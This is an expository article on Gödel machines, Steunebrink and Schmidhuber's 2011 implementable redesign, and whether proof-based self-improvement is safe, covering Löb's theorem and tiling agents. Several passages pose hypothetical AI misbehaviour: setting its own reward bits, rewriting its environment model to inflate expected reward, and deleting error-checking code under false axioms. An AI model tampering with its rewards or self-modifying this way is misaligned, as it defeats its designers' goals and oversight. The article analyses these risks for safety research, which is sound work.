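# Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine implementations and provable self-improvement

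## What is a Gödel machine, and what does it promise?

A Gödel machine is a computer program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite raises its expected utility, a formal measure of success that its designers choose. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, proposed the design in 2003. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 used self-referring formal statements to show that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber's proposal was a specification on paper. In 2011 he and Bas Steunebrink criticized parts of it and published a new version that they intended to be implemented.

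### From Good's speculation to a specification

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known early argument about self-improving machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes the argument and defines the process behind it, recursive self-improvement, as getting better at getting better. Ordinary self-improvement tends to stop producing gains. Yampolskiy's example is a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code: the first pass might gain 20 percent, the second 3 percent, and a few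 passes later nothing.

In a lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber describes his machines as formalising Good's remarks "in a certain sense". The qualification is fair. Good left open what makes one design better than another and how a machine could know it. Schmidhuber answers the first question with a utility function and the second with a proof. But his design has no counterpart to Good's explosion. It doesn't determine how many rewrites the machine will make or how much they will gain, and a machine that never finds a proof keeps its original code.

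### The goal and the working cycle

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the full design and revised it up to a fifth version in December 2006. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, restated it with the same theorems. The machine has a single life of T time steps, and T may be unknown. At each step the hardware carries out one elementary operation on the state s, a string of bits that holds everything in memory, programs included. The environment, Env, sends inputs, and some of the inputs are rewards. The typical utility function is

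u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

The Gödel machine's utility function is the expected sum of the rewards r from the present step to the end of the machine's life, given its own state and that of the world. The probability distribution behind the environment's reactions is μ. The machine doesn't need to be given μ, only a set of candidate distributions that includes it. Computation uses up time steps, so a long search for proofs leaves fewer steps for collecting rewards. Designers may prefer another formal goal, such as maximizing the reward in the worst case.

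The initial software has two parts, a solver and a searcher. The solver interacts with the environment and can start as any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. Alongside it, the searcher looks for useful rewrites by running small programs called proof techniques. Each proof technique writes out a proof line by line and proposes a switchprog, the program that would carry out the rewrite. It can extend its proof only through a few fixed instructions. One appends an axiom, another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines, and a third records the observed contents of part of memory as a theorem with a time stamp. None of the instructions can add an invalid step, so the machine does not need to verify the finished proof separately.

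A further instruction, check(), inspects the last line of the proof. It is looking for a target theorem, a statement of the form

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

The switchbit is a bit in memory that starts at 0, and the machine runs the switchprog only if the bit is set to 1. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future, because matching the theorem to the machine's real state and making the switch both take time. If enough time remains before t₁, check() sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to the switchprog. Otherwise, the search continues. The switchprog may overwrite everything except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the current input. This means it may rewrite the solver, the searcher, the axioms and the utility function.

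A proof of the target theorem only has to establish which of the two utilities is larger, without computing either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. Making the change takes very little of the machine's long lifetime, and it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile even when nobody can calculate the total reward. In another of his examples, pressing a lever brings a reward every time, but the solver begins with a very long preparatory phase. A short proof then shows that the machine should stop preparing and press the lever. In a world that simple, the machine might even delete its own searcher as a waste of time.

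### The axioms

Everything that the machine can prove follows from axioms that its designers put into the initial software. There are six kinds:

- Hardware axioms specify how each operation changes the machine's state from one step to the next.
- Reward axioms fix the costs of operations and the value of particular inputs.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world may react to the machine's outputs. They can be loose (some computable probability distribution produces the inputs) or so tight that the world is fully predictable.
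- Uncertainty and string-manipulation axioms supply standard arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of bits.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of memory at the first step, including the program itself.
- Utility axioms define the overall goal, such as the expected sum of rewards above.

In one of Schmidhuber's reward axioms, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever bits 17 and 18 of the state are "11". The example assumes that only the outside world can change those two bits. With enough axioms this detailed, it is possible to prove how much reward a given piece of code will obtain.

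The initial-state axioms describe a program that includes the axioms themselves, and a finite recipe for rebuilding the initial memory is enough to do this. Schmidhuber explains that software can include a program that prints the software. Such a program, called a quine, stores a text once and prints it twice, first as code and then as the quoted data on which that code operates. Because the program reconstructs the copy when it runs, the text doesn't have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

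Observing the machine while it runs is harder, because the instruction pointer, which marks the current operation, changes while a routine is reading it. Schmidhuber's instruction for turning memory contents into theorems therefore first checks whether reading a region of memory would change it, and does nothing if it would. The machine can sometimes use its code to deduce the values it can't read, but some values can't be deduced either.

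### The Global Optimality Theorem

A Gödel machine accepts the first improvement it can prove, so it could settle for a small gain and miss a larger one that the searcher would have found later. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to rule this out. It assumes a formal utility function and a consistent set of axioms (one that yields no contradiction). Under those assumptions, whenever the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved the target theorem, the utility of running it is higher than the utility of waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

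The proof takes a few lines. The machine faces two options, to switch now or to carry on unchanged. Carrying on unchanged includes continuing the search, finding other switchprogs and running them. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore already contains the value of every rewrite that the searcher might find later. If waiting were the better choice, the inequality would be false, and a consistent system, Schmidhuber argues, could not have proved it. (Whether consistency is enough for that last step is open to question, since a consistent system can still prove something false.)

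The argument is short because the condition for switching already contains nearly everything the proof needs. "Optimal" here means optimal only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher. If the searcher is so slow that it would need the rest of the machine's life to find anything good, continuing to search is worth little. A mediocre rewrite is then better than continuing, and the theorem counts it as "globally optimal". With a faster searcher, the same rewrite may fail the test. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the theorem "expresses optimality with respect to whichever initial proof searcher we choose". The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself.

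Within those terms, the promise is still strong because it extends to later rewrites. The first switchprog may replace the searcher, and the new searcher may accept further changes. The utility of switching includes all these consequences, so a proof of the target theorem must cover them. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no separate level for learning how to learn, or any level above that, because one proof covers them all. The same reasoning answers a common worry that the machine could cheat by installing a bogus utility function that gives enormous rewards for nothing. The machine evaluates each rewrite with its current utility function, and the bogus one is worthless by that measure.

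### How the first searcher looks for proofs

Schmidhuber specifies the initial searcher in detail because so much depends on it. It searches through proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, because a short program can sometimes write a very long proof. A brute-force searcher would list all proofs in order of length, and the time it needs would grow exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher adapts universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973.

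Each proof technique w has a fixed prior probability P(w). In a language with K instructions, a technique of length l might have P(w) = K^(−l), which makes shorter techniques more probable. The search proceeds in phases i = 1, 2, 3, .... In phase i, the searcher runs each technique with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) for at most 2^i × P(w) steps, then undoes its effects on the scratch memory. With four instructions, a technique three instructions long has a probability of 1/64. It first runs in phase 6, for one step, and can run for up to 16 steps in phase 10 and 1,024 in phase 16. No technique takes up much more of the total time than its probability warrants.

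Schmidhuber shows that this search has an optimal order of complexity. If some technique w would prove a theorem of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the search needs at most a constant times f(k). The constant is 1/P(w), which does not grow with the difficulty of the theorem, so order-of-magnitude notation omits it. But it can be enormous. For a technique of 100 instructions in a language with ten instructions, it is 10^100. Schmidhuber himself joked about how little such guarantees can mean in practice, remarking in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final may be only a constant factor slower than the winner.

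His remedy is self-reference, and a comparison with an earlier system, HSEARCH, shows what it adds. Marcus Hutter, then a postdoctoral researcher under Schmidhuber, designed HSEARCH to solve any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best program that provably solves it. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes three processes that run side by side. The first gets 10 percent of the computing time and goes through all proofs in a fixed order, looking for those that show a program is correct and finishes within a certain time. The second, also with 10 percent, computes these time limits for the given input. The third uses the remaining 80 percent to run whichever program has the shortest limit so far. The total time is at most five times the proven limit of the best program, plus a constant times the time needed to calculate that limit,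 plus another constant.

If there is an undiscovered, much faster way of multiplying matrices, and somebody could in principle prove that it works, HSEARCH will come within a factor of five of its speed on large enough matrices. The matrices would have to be extremely large, because HSEARCH also adds a fixed number of steps to the running time, and that number doubles with every extra bit in the length of the required proof. Hutter calls his bounds on such constants "tremendous", and by his formula a 1,000-bit proof puts this one above 10^300 steps.

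HSEARCH can never reduce this constant slowdown, because its proof searcher is fixed. It also has to prove that a program is correct for every possible input, even when the user cares about only one. A Gödel machine's searcher is ordinary code that the machine can replace once it proves that switching to a faster one would be worthwhile, and it has to prove only what bears on the machine's own reward. In principle, then, a Gödel machine can remove both of HSEARCH's slowdowns. But it has to find the first such proof with its initial searcher, and until then it runs with that searcher's full constant slowdown. Yampolskiy therefore classifies Gödel machines as brute-force search, optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. That fits the generic searcher of 2003, but it need not hold for a machine that starts with better-chosen axioms or a more specialised searcher, both of which Schmidhuber's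 design allows.

### Improvements that the machine must ignore

Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. By Gödel's result, if the axioms are consistent and cover arithmetic, there are truths they cannot establish, and the usefulness of a given rewrite may be one of them. Hutter's paper proves HSEARCH correct, but Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to him that the proof system inside HSEARCH cannot prove this. If it could, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible for a consistent system of this kind. Schmidhuber grants that one can construct environments and utility functions for which a Gödel machine will never prove any target theorem. He thinks the general undecidability results are less damaging than they look, because they concern infinite classes of functions, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

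The more ordinary obstacle is that the proof for a rewrite may be too long to store, or to find in time to be useful. The machine passes over that rewrite too. Schmidhuber admitted in 2009 that the theorem provers of the day could not prove non-trivial theorems in reasonable time without human help at the crucial points.

Schmidhuber's reply to both difficulties is that people are no better off. Where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, he writes, "humans cannot do much either", and where a proof is hard to find, it is hard for humans too. This is reasonable as a claim about proof, but it leaves open whether proof is the right requirement. Engineers seldom prove that a change to a program will raise its lifetime performance. They try it, measure the result, and undo it if it fails. Schmidhuber had built learners that work this way in the 1990s, using the success-story algorithm, which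 undoes any self-modification that has not led to faster reward. He regards the Gödel machine as theoretically much more powerful, because measured success in the past does not make a change provably optimal. But a learner that works by trial can adopt a good change that nobody can prove good, at the risk of adopting some bad ones.

A Gödel machine can make some use of evidence. Its utility is an expected value, its observations can enter proofs as theorems, and it may be able to prove that an experiment is worth running before knowing the result. But each of these uses still requires a formal proof from axioms about the environment, which someone has to write first. In both papers, Schmidhuber left the choice of axioms as the open practical question, asking which general theorems the designers should supply at the outset so that the first searcher does not have to prove them from scratch.

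## How did the 2011 paper redesign the machine so that it could be built?

When Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, set about building a Gödel machine, they found that the formulas at the centre of the design were hard to turn into code, which added to the practical difficulty of choosing the axioms. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) sets out three complaints and a new specification that deals with all of them. The six-page paper appeared in the proceedings of AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence.

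Steunebrink and Schmidhuber first object that the original utility function adds up rewards over future time steps, which a program cannot directly access. To find the reward at step 5,000, the program has to work out what it will be executing by then, and the formula doesn't specify how to do that.

The second complaint is that the target theorem compares a state with switchbit 1 to the same state with switchbit 0, but doesn't mention the switchprog. The separate procedure check() connects the switchbit to the switchprog, so a proof has to derive that connection from the procedure's code. The last complaint is that the utility function refers to the environment, the distribution μ, the lifetime T and the reward function r. A program can calculate only with what is in its own memory, and it is not obvious how the state s encodes any of these four.

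### Continuations instead of time steps

Since each time step is the execution of one instruction, a machine that can represent the instructions it is going to execute has a view of its own future. Programmers call such a representation a continuation, and it is a standard notion in languages such as Lisp and Scheme. It is the opposite of a call stack, the record a computer keeps of the procedure calls that led to the present point. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber give this example:

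{ A(); if B() then C() else D() }

The program first expands A, replacing the name with the instructions inside that procedure, and executes them. Then it does the same with B. The result of B determines whether C or D comes next, so there is no reason to expand either before B has run. In all but the simplest programs, some of the continuation stays unexpanded until execution gets close to it.

To calculate with such forks, the machine must represent where they can lead, so a continuation c in the 2011 design includes a set K of possible outcomes of its first instruction. Each outcome is a pair, the next state and the next continuation. The continuation also includes κ, which assigns a probability to each pair. Suppose A has finished and B is a single instruction that returns true or false with equal probability. K then contains one pair with the continuation {C()} and one with {D()}, and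 κ gives each a probability of one half.

### The recursive utility function

The new utility function takes a state and a continuation. Slightly condensed, it is

u_s̄(s, c) = E_{μ_s, M_s} [ r_s̄(s, env) + E_{κ_c, K_c} [ u_s̄(s′, c′) | env ] ]

Here M is a set of bit strings, each describing one environment that the machine treats as possible, and μ gives their probabilities. As the subscripts show, the machine stores M and μ in the state s, K and κ in the continuation c, and the functions u and r in another state, s̄. The utility of running c from s is the expected reward of s plus the expected utility of the state and continuation that follow. In the example, if C would lead to a total reward of 6 and D to 2, and the state before B gives no reward, the utility is ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4.

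Most instructions have only one possible outcome. K then contains a single pair (s′, c′), and the formula shrinks to

u_s̄(s, c) = E_{μ_s, M_s} [ r_s̄(s, ·) ] + u_s̄(s′, c′)

Applying this again to s′, and then to each state after it, turns the utility of a chain of such instructions into a sum of expected rewards, much as in the original. Nearly all the terms are zero. If the solver is a reinforcement learner (a program that learns from rewards), a state can bring a reward only immediately after an instruction that receives input.

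The lifetime T no longer appears. The machine's life ends when K is empty, because there is no next instruction, and the recursion stops there. This creates a problem for a machine that never stops, because the recursion has no discount factor to shrink distant rewards, and the paper puts no limit on the rewards or the number of steps. If a machine earned one point every 100 instructions forever, its utility would be infinite. It would also be infinite after a rewrite that let the machine earn a point every 80 instructions, so the machine could not prove that the rewrite was better.

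Other formal models avoid this problem. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes one by Orseau and Ring in which every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the machine multiplies it by a discount factor. The discount factors add up to a finite number, so the total reward is finite even if the machine runs forever. The 2011 machine needs something similar, or a known limit on how long it will run.

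### The evaluating state and the evaluated state

In the formula, the evaluating state, s̄, is the machine as it is now, with its present utility function. The evaluated state, s, is one the machine is considering, perhaps one that a rewrite would produce. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber call it crucial that u and r come from s̄.

Suppose a switchprog changes the reward function so that every instruction earns a million points. If the machine took r from the evaluated state, each state after the rewrite would count for a million points, and the machine would approve the rewrite because of the new rewards. With r taken from s̄, the machine scores those same states by its old rewards. The rewrite then gains nothing and uses up some instructions, so it fails the test. Schmidhuber had already argued in 2009 that the machine would reject bogus utility functions, and the 2011 notation makes the reason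 explicit in the formula.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes the same distinction. It defines a "hedonistic" agent, which judges the future by the utility function it will have then, and a "realistic" agent, which uses its current utility function and takes into account how self-modification will change its behaviour. The 2011 machine is realistic in this sense. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if it evaluates changes by its present one and requires a strict gain.

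Steunebrink and Schmidhuber take the model of the environment, M and μ, from the evaluated state because a useful machine learns about the world as it runs. Its continuation will include instructions that update the model, and the evaluation should use those updates. But a switchprog could also leave the reward function alone and rewrite the model to give a probability of 1 to a world full of rewards. Under the current formula, the machine would then calculate its later rewards in that invented world and rate the rewrite very highly. The paper does not discuss this problem. Preventing it would require a further condition, for example that only observations may change the model.

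### The revised target theorem

With continuations available, the target theorem can name the programs that it compares:

u_s̄( s, {wait_until(t); switchprog()} ) > u_s̄( s, {scheduler()} )

On the left side of the inequality, the machine waits until time t and then runs the switchprog. On the right side, it carries on as usual by running the scheduler, the procedure that alternates between solver and searcher, and so continues to search for other rewrites. The design no longer uses a switchbit. The searcher has to find a switchprog, a time t and a state s, expected to arise before t, for which it can prove the inequality.

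The switchprog may overwrite the scheduler, so its last instruction must start a scheduler, either the old one or a replacement, for the machine to keep working. Without that instruction, the continuation would be empty and the machine would stop. It would receive no further rewards, so the left side would normally be too small to pass.

In 2009 Schmidhuber had also offered a relaxed theorem with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber give only the strict inequality. They repeated the new formulas in a chapter of Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which relates its own self-inspecting program to the Gödel machine, still uses the older sum up to T and the older optimality theorem.

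### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates what the theorem requires. A machine has 1,000,000 instructions left, and its scheduler divides them equally between the solver and the searcher. The solver needs 100 instructions for each task, and each task earns a reward of 1. The searcher finds a rewrite that reduces the solver's instructions per task from 100 to 80 and takes 20,000 instructions to carry out.

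Suppose the searcher would never find anything else. Carrying on then gives 500,000 / 100 = 5,000. Switching leaves 980,000 instructions, half of them for the solver, and gives 490,000 / 80 = 6,125, so the machine should switch.

Suppose that running the solver and searcher for another 200,000 instructions in total would find a version that needs only 50 instructions per task and takes no time to install. The right side of the theorem has to include that discovery, but the left side includes it only if the first rewrite leaves the search intact.

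| Choice | Reward before the better version | Reward after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100,000 / 100 = 1,000 | 400,000 / 50 = 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Switch, search intact | 100,000 / 80 = 1,250 | 390,000 / 50 = 7,800 | 9,050 |
| Switch, search spoiled | 490,000 / 80 = 6,125 | none, as the search never finds it | 6,125 |

The machine still gains points from the rewrite if the search keeps working, but only 50. If the rewrite breaks the search, the machine loses 2,875 points by accepting it, even though the rewrite does make its solver faster.

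The delay before the better version is found also matters. If that version were only 100,000 instructions away, carrying on would give 9,500, while switching would give 9,425 even if it left the search intact. The two choices give the same result at a delay of 160,000 instructions. Whether the machine should accept the rewrite therefore depends on a version that its searcher has not yet found, and the proof has to account for this.

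The example also keeps the scheduler fixed, but a real machine could change it. If a rewrite took the same 20,000 instructions, installed the 80-instruction version and gave the solver all the remaining time, the machine would complete 980,000 / 80 = 12,250 tasks, more than in any row of the table.

### Two routes to a proof

The revised theorem does not specify how the searcher should establish it. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe a top-down approach, a bottom-up approach, and hybrids of the two. This choice makes the design a "family" of implementations.

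On the top-down route, the searcher starts with a candidate switchprog, which might apply the kind of optimization that compilers use to speed up code. The searcher picks a switching time t far enough ahead to leave time for the evaluation, makes s a copy of the current state, and runs both continuations on the copy so that nothing they do can damage the live machine. If the inequality is false, or time t passes before the evaluation finishes, the searcher drops the candidate and generates another. If the inequality is true, the machine replaces its current state with s, waits until t and runs the switchprog.

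This sounds like ordinary software testing, and its advantage is that the searcher does not have to happen to find a useful theorem. But the copy contains only the machine. The machine's own model M has to supply the outside world, so the test can be no more accurate than that model. Chance adds a further difficulty, because an exact expected value must cover every possible course of events, and 20 successive two-way forks produce 2^20 of them, over a million.

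Even a future without forks takes a long time to run. In the worked example, running both continuations to the end would take almost 2,000,000 instructions, twice what the machine has left. The rewrite earns nothing for its first 20,000 instructions and, if the search finds nothing else, catches up with the unchanged machine only after 100,000, so a shorter test would show a good rewrite as a loss. The searcher therefore needs a more ordinary kind of proof to cover the part of the future that it has not run.

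The copy can also become outdated. If the solver keeps working during the test, by time t the live machine will have received inputs, and perhaps learned things, that the copy lacks. Taken literally, the step that replaces the current state with s would discard these. Freezing the solver during the test would avoid the mismatch, but the example machine would then miss 1,000 tasks during a test of 200,000 instructions.

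Steunebrink discussed this trade-off again in Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that collaborated with him on the project. He explains that automated reasoning techniques commonly assume that their data do not change during reasoning. A program that reasons about its own running state violates that assumption. He thought a static copy was "probably easier to deal with", but found reasoning about the running state more interesting.

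The bottom-up route is closer to the 2003 machine. The searcher derives theorems from the axioms until one matches the target theorem, so it doesn't have to simulate the future. Once it has proved that every task will take 80 instructions, it can calculate the total for the next million tasks in a few lines of arithmetic. But most theorems have nothing to do with rewriting the machine, and the searcher may have to go through an enormous number of them before it reaches the target.

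Even an unlimited search would miss the useful rewrites that have no proof. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), there are infinitely many of these, because a program can list all the provable improvements, but no program can do the same for the true ones. That result concerns an infinite supply of possible rewrites, but for a machine with a million instructions left, the length of the list matters more.

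Steunebrink and Schmidhuber say that hybrids are possible but don't describe one. In one possible hybrid, the searcher could take a candidate from a stock of compiler optimizations, prove that the shortened code gives the same results as the old code, and run it briefly on a copy to count its instructions. For the example machine, this could supply the figures of 80 and 20,000 with little computation. The machine would still have to prove something about the value of continuing the search, which this method would not supply.

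### HSEARCH as the initial program

A Gödel machine performs no better than its initial solver until it first rewrites itself. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggest starting with HSEARCH, Hutter's general problem solver. The machine may replace HSEARCH if it proves that another method would work better. If it never finds such a proof, it keeps HSEARCH and Hutter's guarantee about its speed on large enough inputs.

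The factor of five in that guarantee would become ten if the scheduler gave the searcher half the time, though *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports, citing a personal communication from Hutter, that the five can be reduced to just above one. HSEARCH's huge fixed number of extra steps is a far more serious problem, because the machine in the worked example would use up its million instructions long before the guarantee affected its rewards.

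## Does requiring a proof make self-improvement safe, and can the machine supply one?

A Gödel machine that finds no proof keeps the program it started with. This makes the design slow but appealing to people who worry about recursive self-improvement. A system that rewrites itself many times could damage its own goals, and every later version would build on the damage.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explained why testing is a weak defence against this. The post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced a paper he had written with Marcello Herreshoff. If each rewrite has an independent 1 percent chance of ruining the goals, the chance that at least one of a hundred rewrites does so is about 63 percent. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if designers are 99 percent sure that their axioms are true,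 the risk from false axioms stays at 1 percent however many rewrites follow.

Yudkowsky's case for proof doesn't cover everything a Gödel machine has to prove. It concerns changes to code inside a computer chip, where events are almost fully predictable, and he calls first-order logic a poor fit for most of the world outside the chip. A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite raises its reward over a lifetime in that outside world.

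### What the proof protects

Schmidhuber's rule that the machine evaluates each rewrite with its current utility function keeps out bogus goals but still allows useful changes, such as a faster way to calculate the same utility. The rule also guards against gradual drift, because the machine uses its original goals to evaluate all later rewrites in the first proof.

Requiring a proof does not guarantee that the machine's goals stay the same. If someone outside offered the machine enough reward for adopting a different utility function, the change could score higher under the old one.

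The rule protects bad goals as well as good ones. Schmidhuber's sample axiom rewards the machine whenever two bits in memory are "11", which works only if the machine cannot set those bits itself. If it could, it might prove that it should set them to "11" and leave them there. The proof would be correct, but the machine would do nothing its designers wanted.

### Is it harmless to add a searcher?

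Steunebrink and Schmidhuber claimed in 2011 that "gödelizing" a solver, which means running it inside a Gödel machine, is always harmless. The solver gives up some of its processing time, say half, and the machine replaces the solver only after proving that the replacement is better. They also cautioned that a badly chosen utility function leads to a poor program.

Giving the searcher half the processing time can greatly reduce the machine's performance. The machine in the earlier worked example would complete 10,000 tasks if its solver had all million instructions, but completes 5,000 with half of them. If the searcher never finds anything, the machine never recovers the loss. Schmidhuber's examples include a robot that dies if it runs out of fuel or falls off a cliff, and such a robot may not survive if its solver gets only half the processing time.

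False axioms are a more serious problem, because they can justify a harmful rewrite. Schmidhuber mentions that designers might assume that the current input always identifies the state of the environment completely. This would make memories of earlier inputs useless, so the machine may be able to prove that it should delete them to save time. If the assumption is false, the machine will have deleted information it needs. Similarly, from the axiom that memory never changes by accident, the machine could prove that its error-checking code wastes time, and remove it. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic machine should work with statements that hold only with some probability.

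That suggestion would also help with contradictions. The machine turns its observations into theorems, so if an axiom implies that a bit will be 0 and the machine reads a 1, it has proved a contradiction. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including a target theorem for any switchprog. If the axiom instead gave the 0 a probability of 0.99, reading a 1 would not contradict it.

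"Harmless" therefore holds only if the axioms are true, the utility function measures what the designers want, and the solver can spare the time.

### Consistent axioms and sound axioms

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent. Soundness is a stronger condition, which requires that everything the system proves is true. Schmidhuber does not distinguish between the two, but a short argument shows where consistency is enough.

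Suppose the system proves that switching earns more than carrying on, when it actually earns less. If both totals come from finite arithmetic calculations, the system can also work through those calculations and prove the correct comparison. It would then have proved two contradictory statements, which a consistent system cannot do. Schmidhuber's assumption that the system is consistent is therefore enough to rule out proofs of false comparisons of this kind.

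A machine with consistent axioms can still prove that a bad change is an improvement when the comparison depends on a process with no fixed end. For example, one can add to ordinary arithmetic the false axiom that ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction. Gödel's work implies that the enlarged system is still consistent if arithmetic is, yet it proves that a program searching for the contradiction will eventually find it. A machine that uses this system, with no fixed lifetime and a large reward for finding the contradiction, could then prove that it should drop everything else to search, and it would search forever.

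Claims about the outside world can more easily be false. Calculation can't refute a false environment axiom, and the system can remain consistent until an observation contradicts it. So in general, the axioms must be sound. Fallenstein and Soares express this condition for their own proof-checking agent by saying that people who believe its theorems are true can believe its choices are safe.

### The Löbian obstacle

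The designers may believe that their axioms are sound, but the machine cannot prove that they are, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that a formal system containing arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true" only for statements S that the system also proves.

If S is the false statement 0 = 1, then saying that S is true if the system proves it amounts to saying that the system cannot prove 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1.

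This matters for self-improvement because a machine usually cannot predict what its successor will prove, since it would otherwise have little need for the successor. It has to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem for "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like floor tiles. The most direct way of formalizing such an agent failed because of Löb's theorem, a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle.

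The 2014 paper by Fallenstein and Soares locates the step that fails. Their agent has three parts:

- A fallback policy supplies a default action for every observation. It might be to do nothing.
- A suggester, which is clever but not fully trusted, proposes a different action a, together with a proof.
- A checker verifies the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default.

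After an observation o, the suggester has to prove

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default action)

where EU is expected utility. Now suppose that the action a replaces the agent with a successor built in the same way, with a new suggester and a new fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the new fallback policy, if the successor always followed it, would do at least as well as the old one. It remains to prove that the successor's actual choices are at least as good as its own defaults.

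The agent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will either take its default action or have a valid proof that some other action is at least as good. In the first case there is nothing more to show. In the second, the agent knows only that a proof will exist. To conclude that the other action really is at least as good, it must prove that everything the successor's theory proves is true.

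If the successor uses the same theory as the agent, that theory cannot prove its own comparisons correct unless it is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved its own comparisons correct would also have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new default, which would make the default the worst one available.

### Which rewrites the obstacle blocks

Fallenstein and Soares apply the result to Gödel machines. They treat a Gödel machine as an agent of this kind whose fallback is to rewrite itself into another such agent, and so on. Leaving the code unchanged counts as a rewrite into an identical machine. On this reading, a Gödel machine cannot approve a successor that checks proofs in the same theory, even an exact copy of itself. It can still approve successors with weaker theories, because a strong theory can prove a weaker one trustworthy. They call this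 restriction undesirable, since with each rewrite the machine would lose some of its power to prove things.

They also find a problem on the other side of the target theorem, where the machine carries on unchanged. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that its future self might find a contradiction, use it to "prove" that some arbitrary rewrite is good, and happen to pick the best one possible. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

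This objection does not hold for every Gödel machine, because the machine can sometimes prove an upper limit on the reward any future version could earn. In Schmidhuber's lever example, pressing the lever at once brings the maximum reward from then on, and any delay loses some of it. The machine can prove that switching is better without relying on any future proof, because even the best possible successor could not recover the reward lost by waiting.

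Other cases are harder than they look, including Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. A faster searcher reaches its next rewrite sooner, but this helps only if that rewrite is good. To prove that it is good, the machine again needs to trust proofs it has not seen.

Löb's theorem is, in principle, less of an obstacle for a machine with a limited lifetime. A machine that will stop after a known number of steps can find proofs only up to a certain length, and the theorem does not prevent a theory from proving that none of its proofs below a fixed length leads to a contradiction. But the direct way to prove this is to check every possible proof, and there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, more than 10^300.

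### Does the first proof settle the matter?

A decade before the objection appeared in this form, Schmidhuber had addressed the related question of what prevents later self-changes from being destructive. He wrote that this is "fully taken care of" because the machine makes its first change only if that change is provably useful for all the later changes it affects.

Schmidhuber's answer addresses a worry about safety. If the axioms are sound and the machine has proved the target theorem, that proof already covers the later changes. His answer doesn't address the Löbian obstacle, which concerns whether the machine can find such a proof at all. The machine has to reason about its successors' proofs because he requires one proof to cover every later rewrite.

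His other standard reply, that people can't do much either when no proof exists, is also weaker here. A programmer who trusts the axioms can see that if a machine installs an exact copy of itself, the copy is no more dangerous than the original. The programmer relies on the axioms being sound, which the machine cannot derive from the axioms themselves.

### The procrastination paradox

If the machine is given the missing belief as an axiom, so that it may assume that whatever its own theory proves is true, the resulting theory is inconsistent, by Gödel's result. Fallenstein and Soares give an example in which self-trust leads to an obviously bad decision.

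An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting is still fine. Since it trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it may wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

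In their formal version, pressing the button has a utility of 1 and is the default action. The agent waits if it can prove that waiting is worth at least 1. The self-trust axiom lets it prove this every time, so it waits forever and gets a utility of 0. If the agent instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that its next self is trustworthy. The argument for waiting then fails, so the agent presses the button and avoids the paradox.

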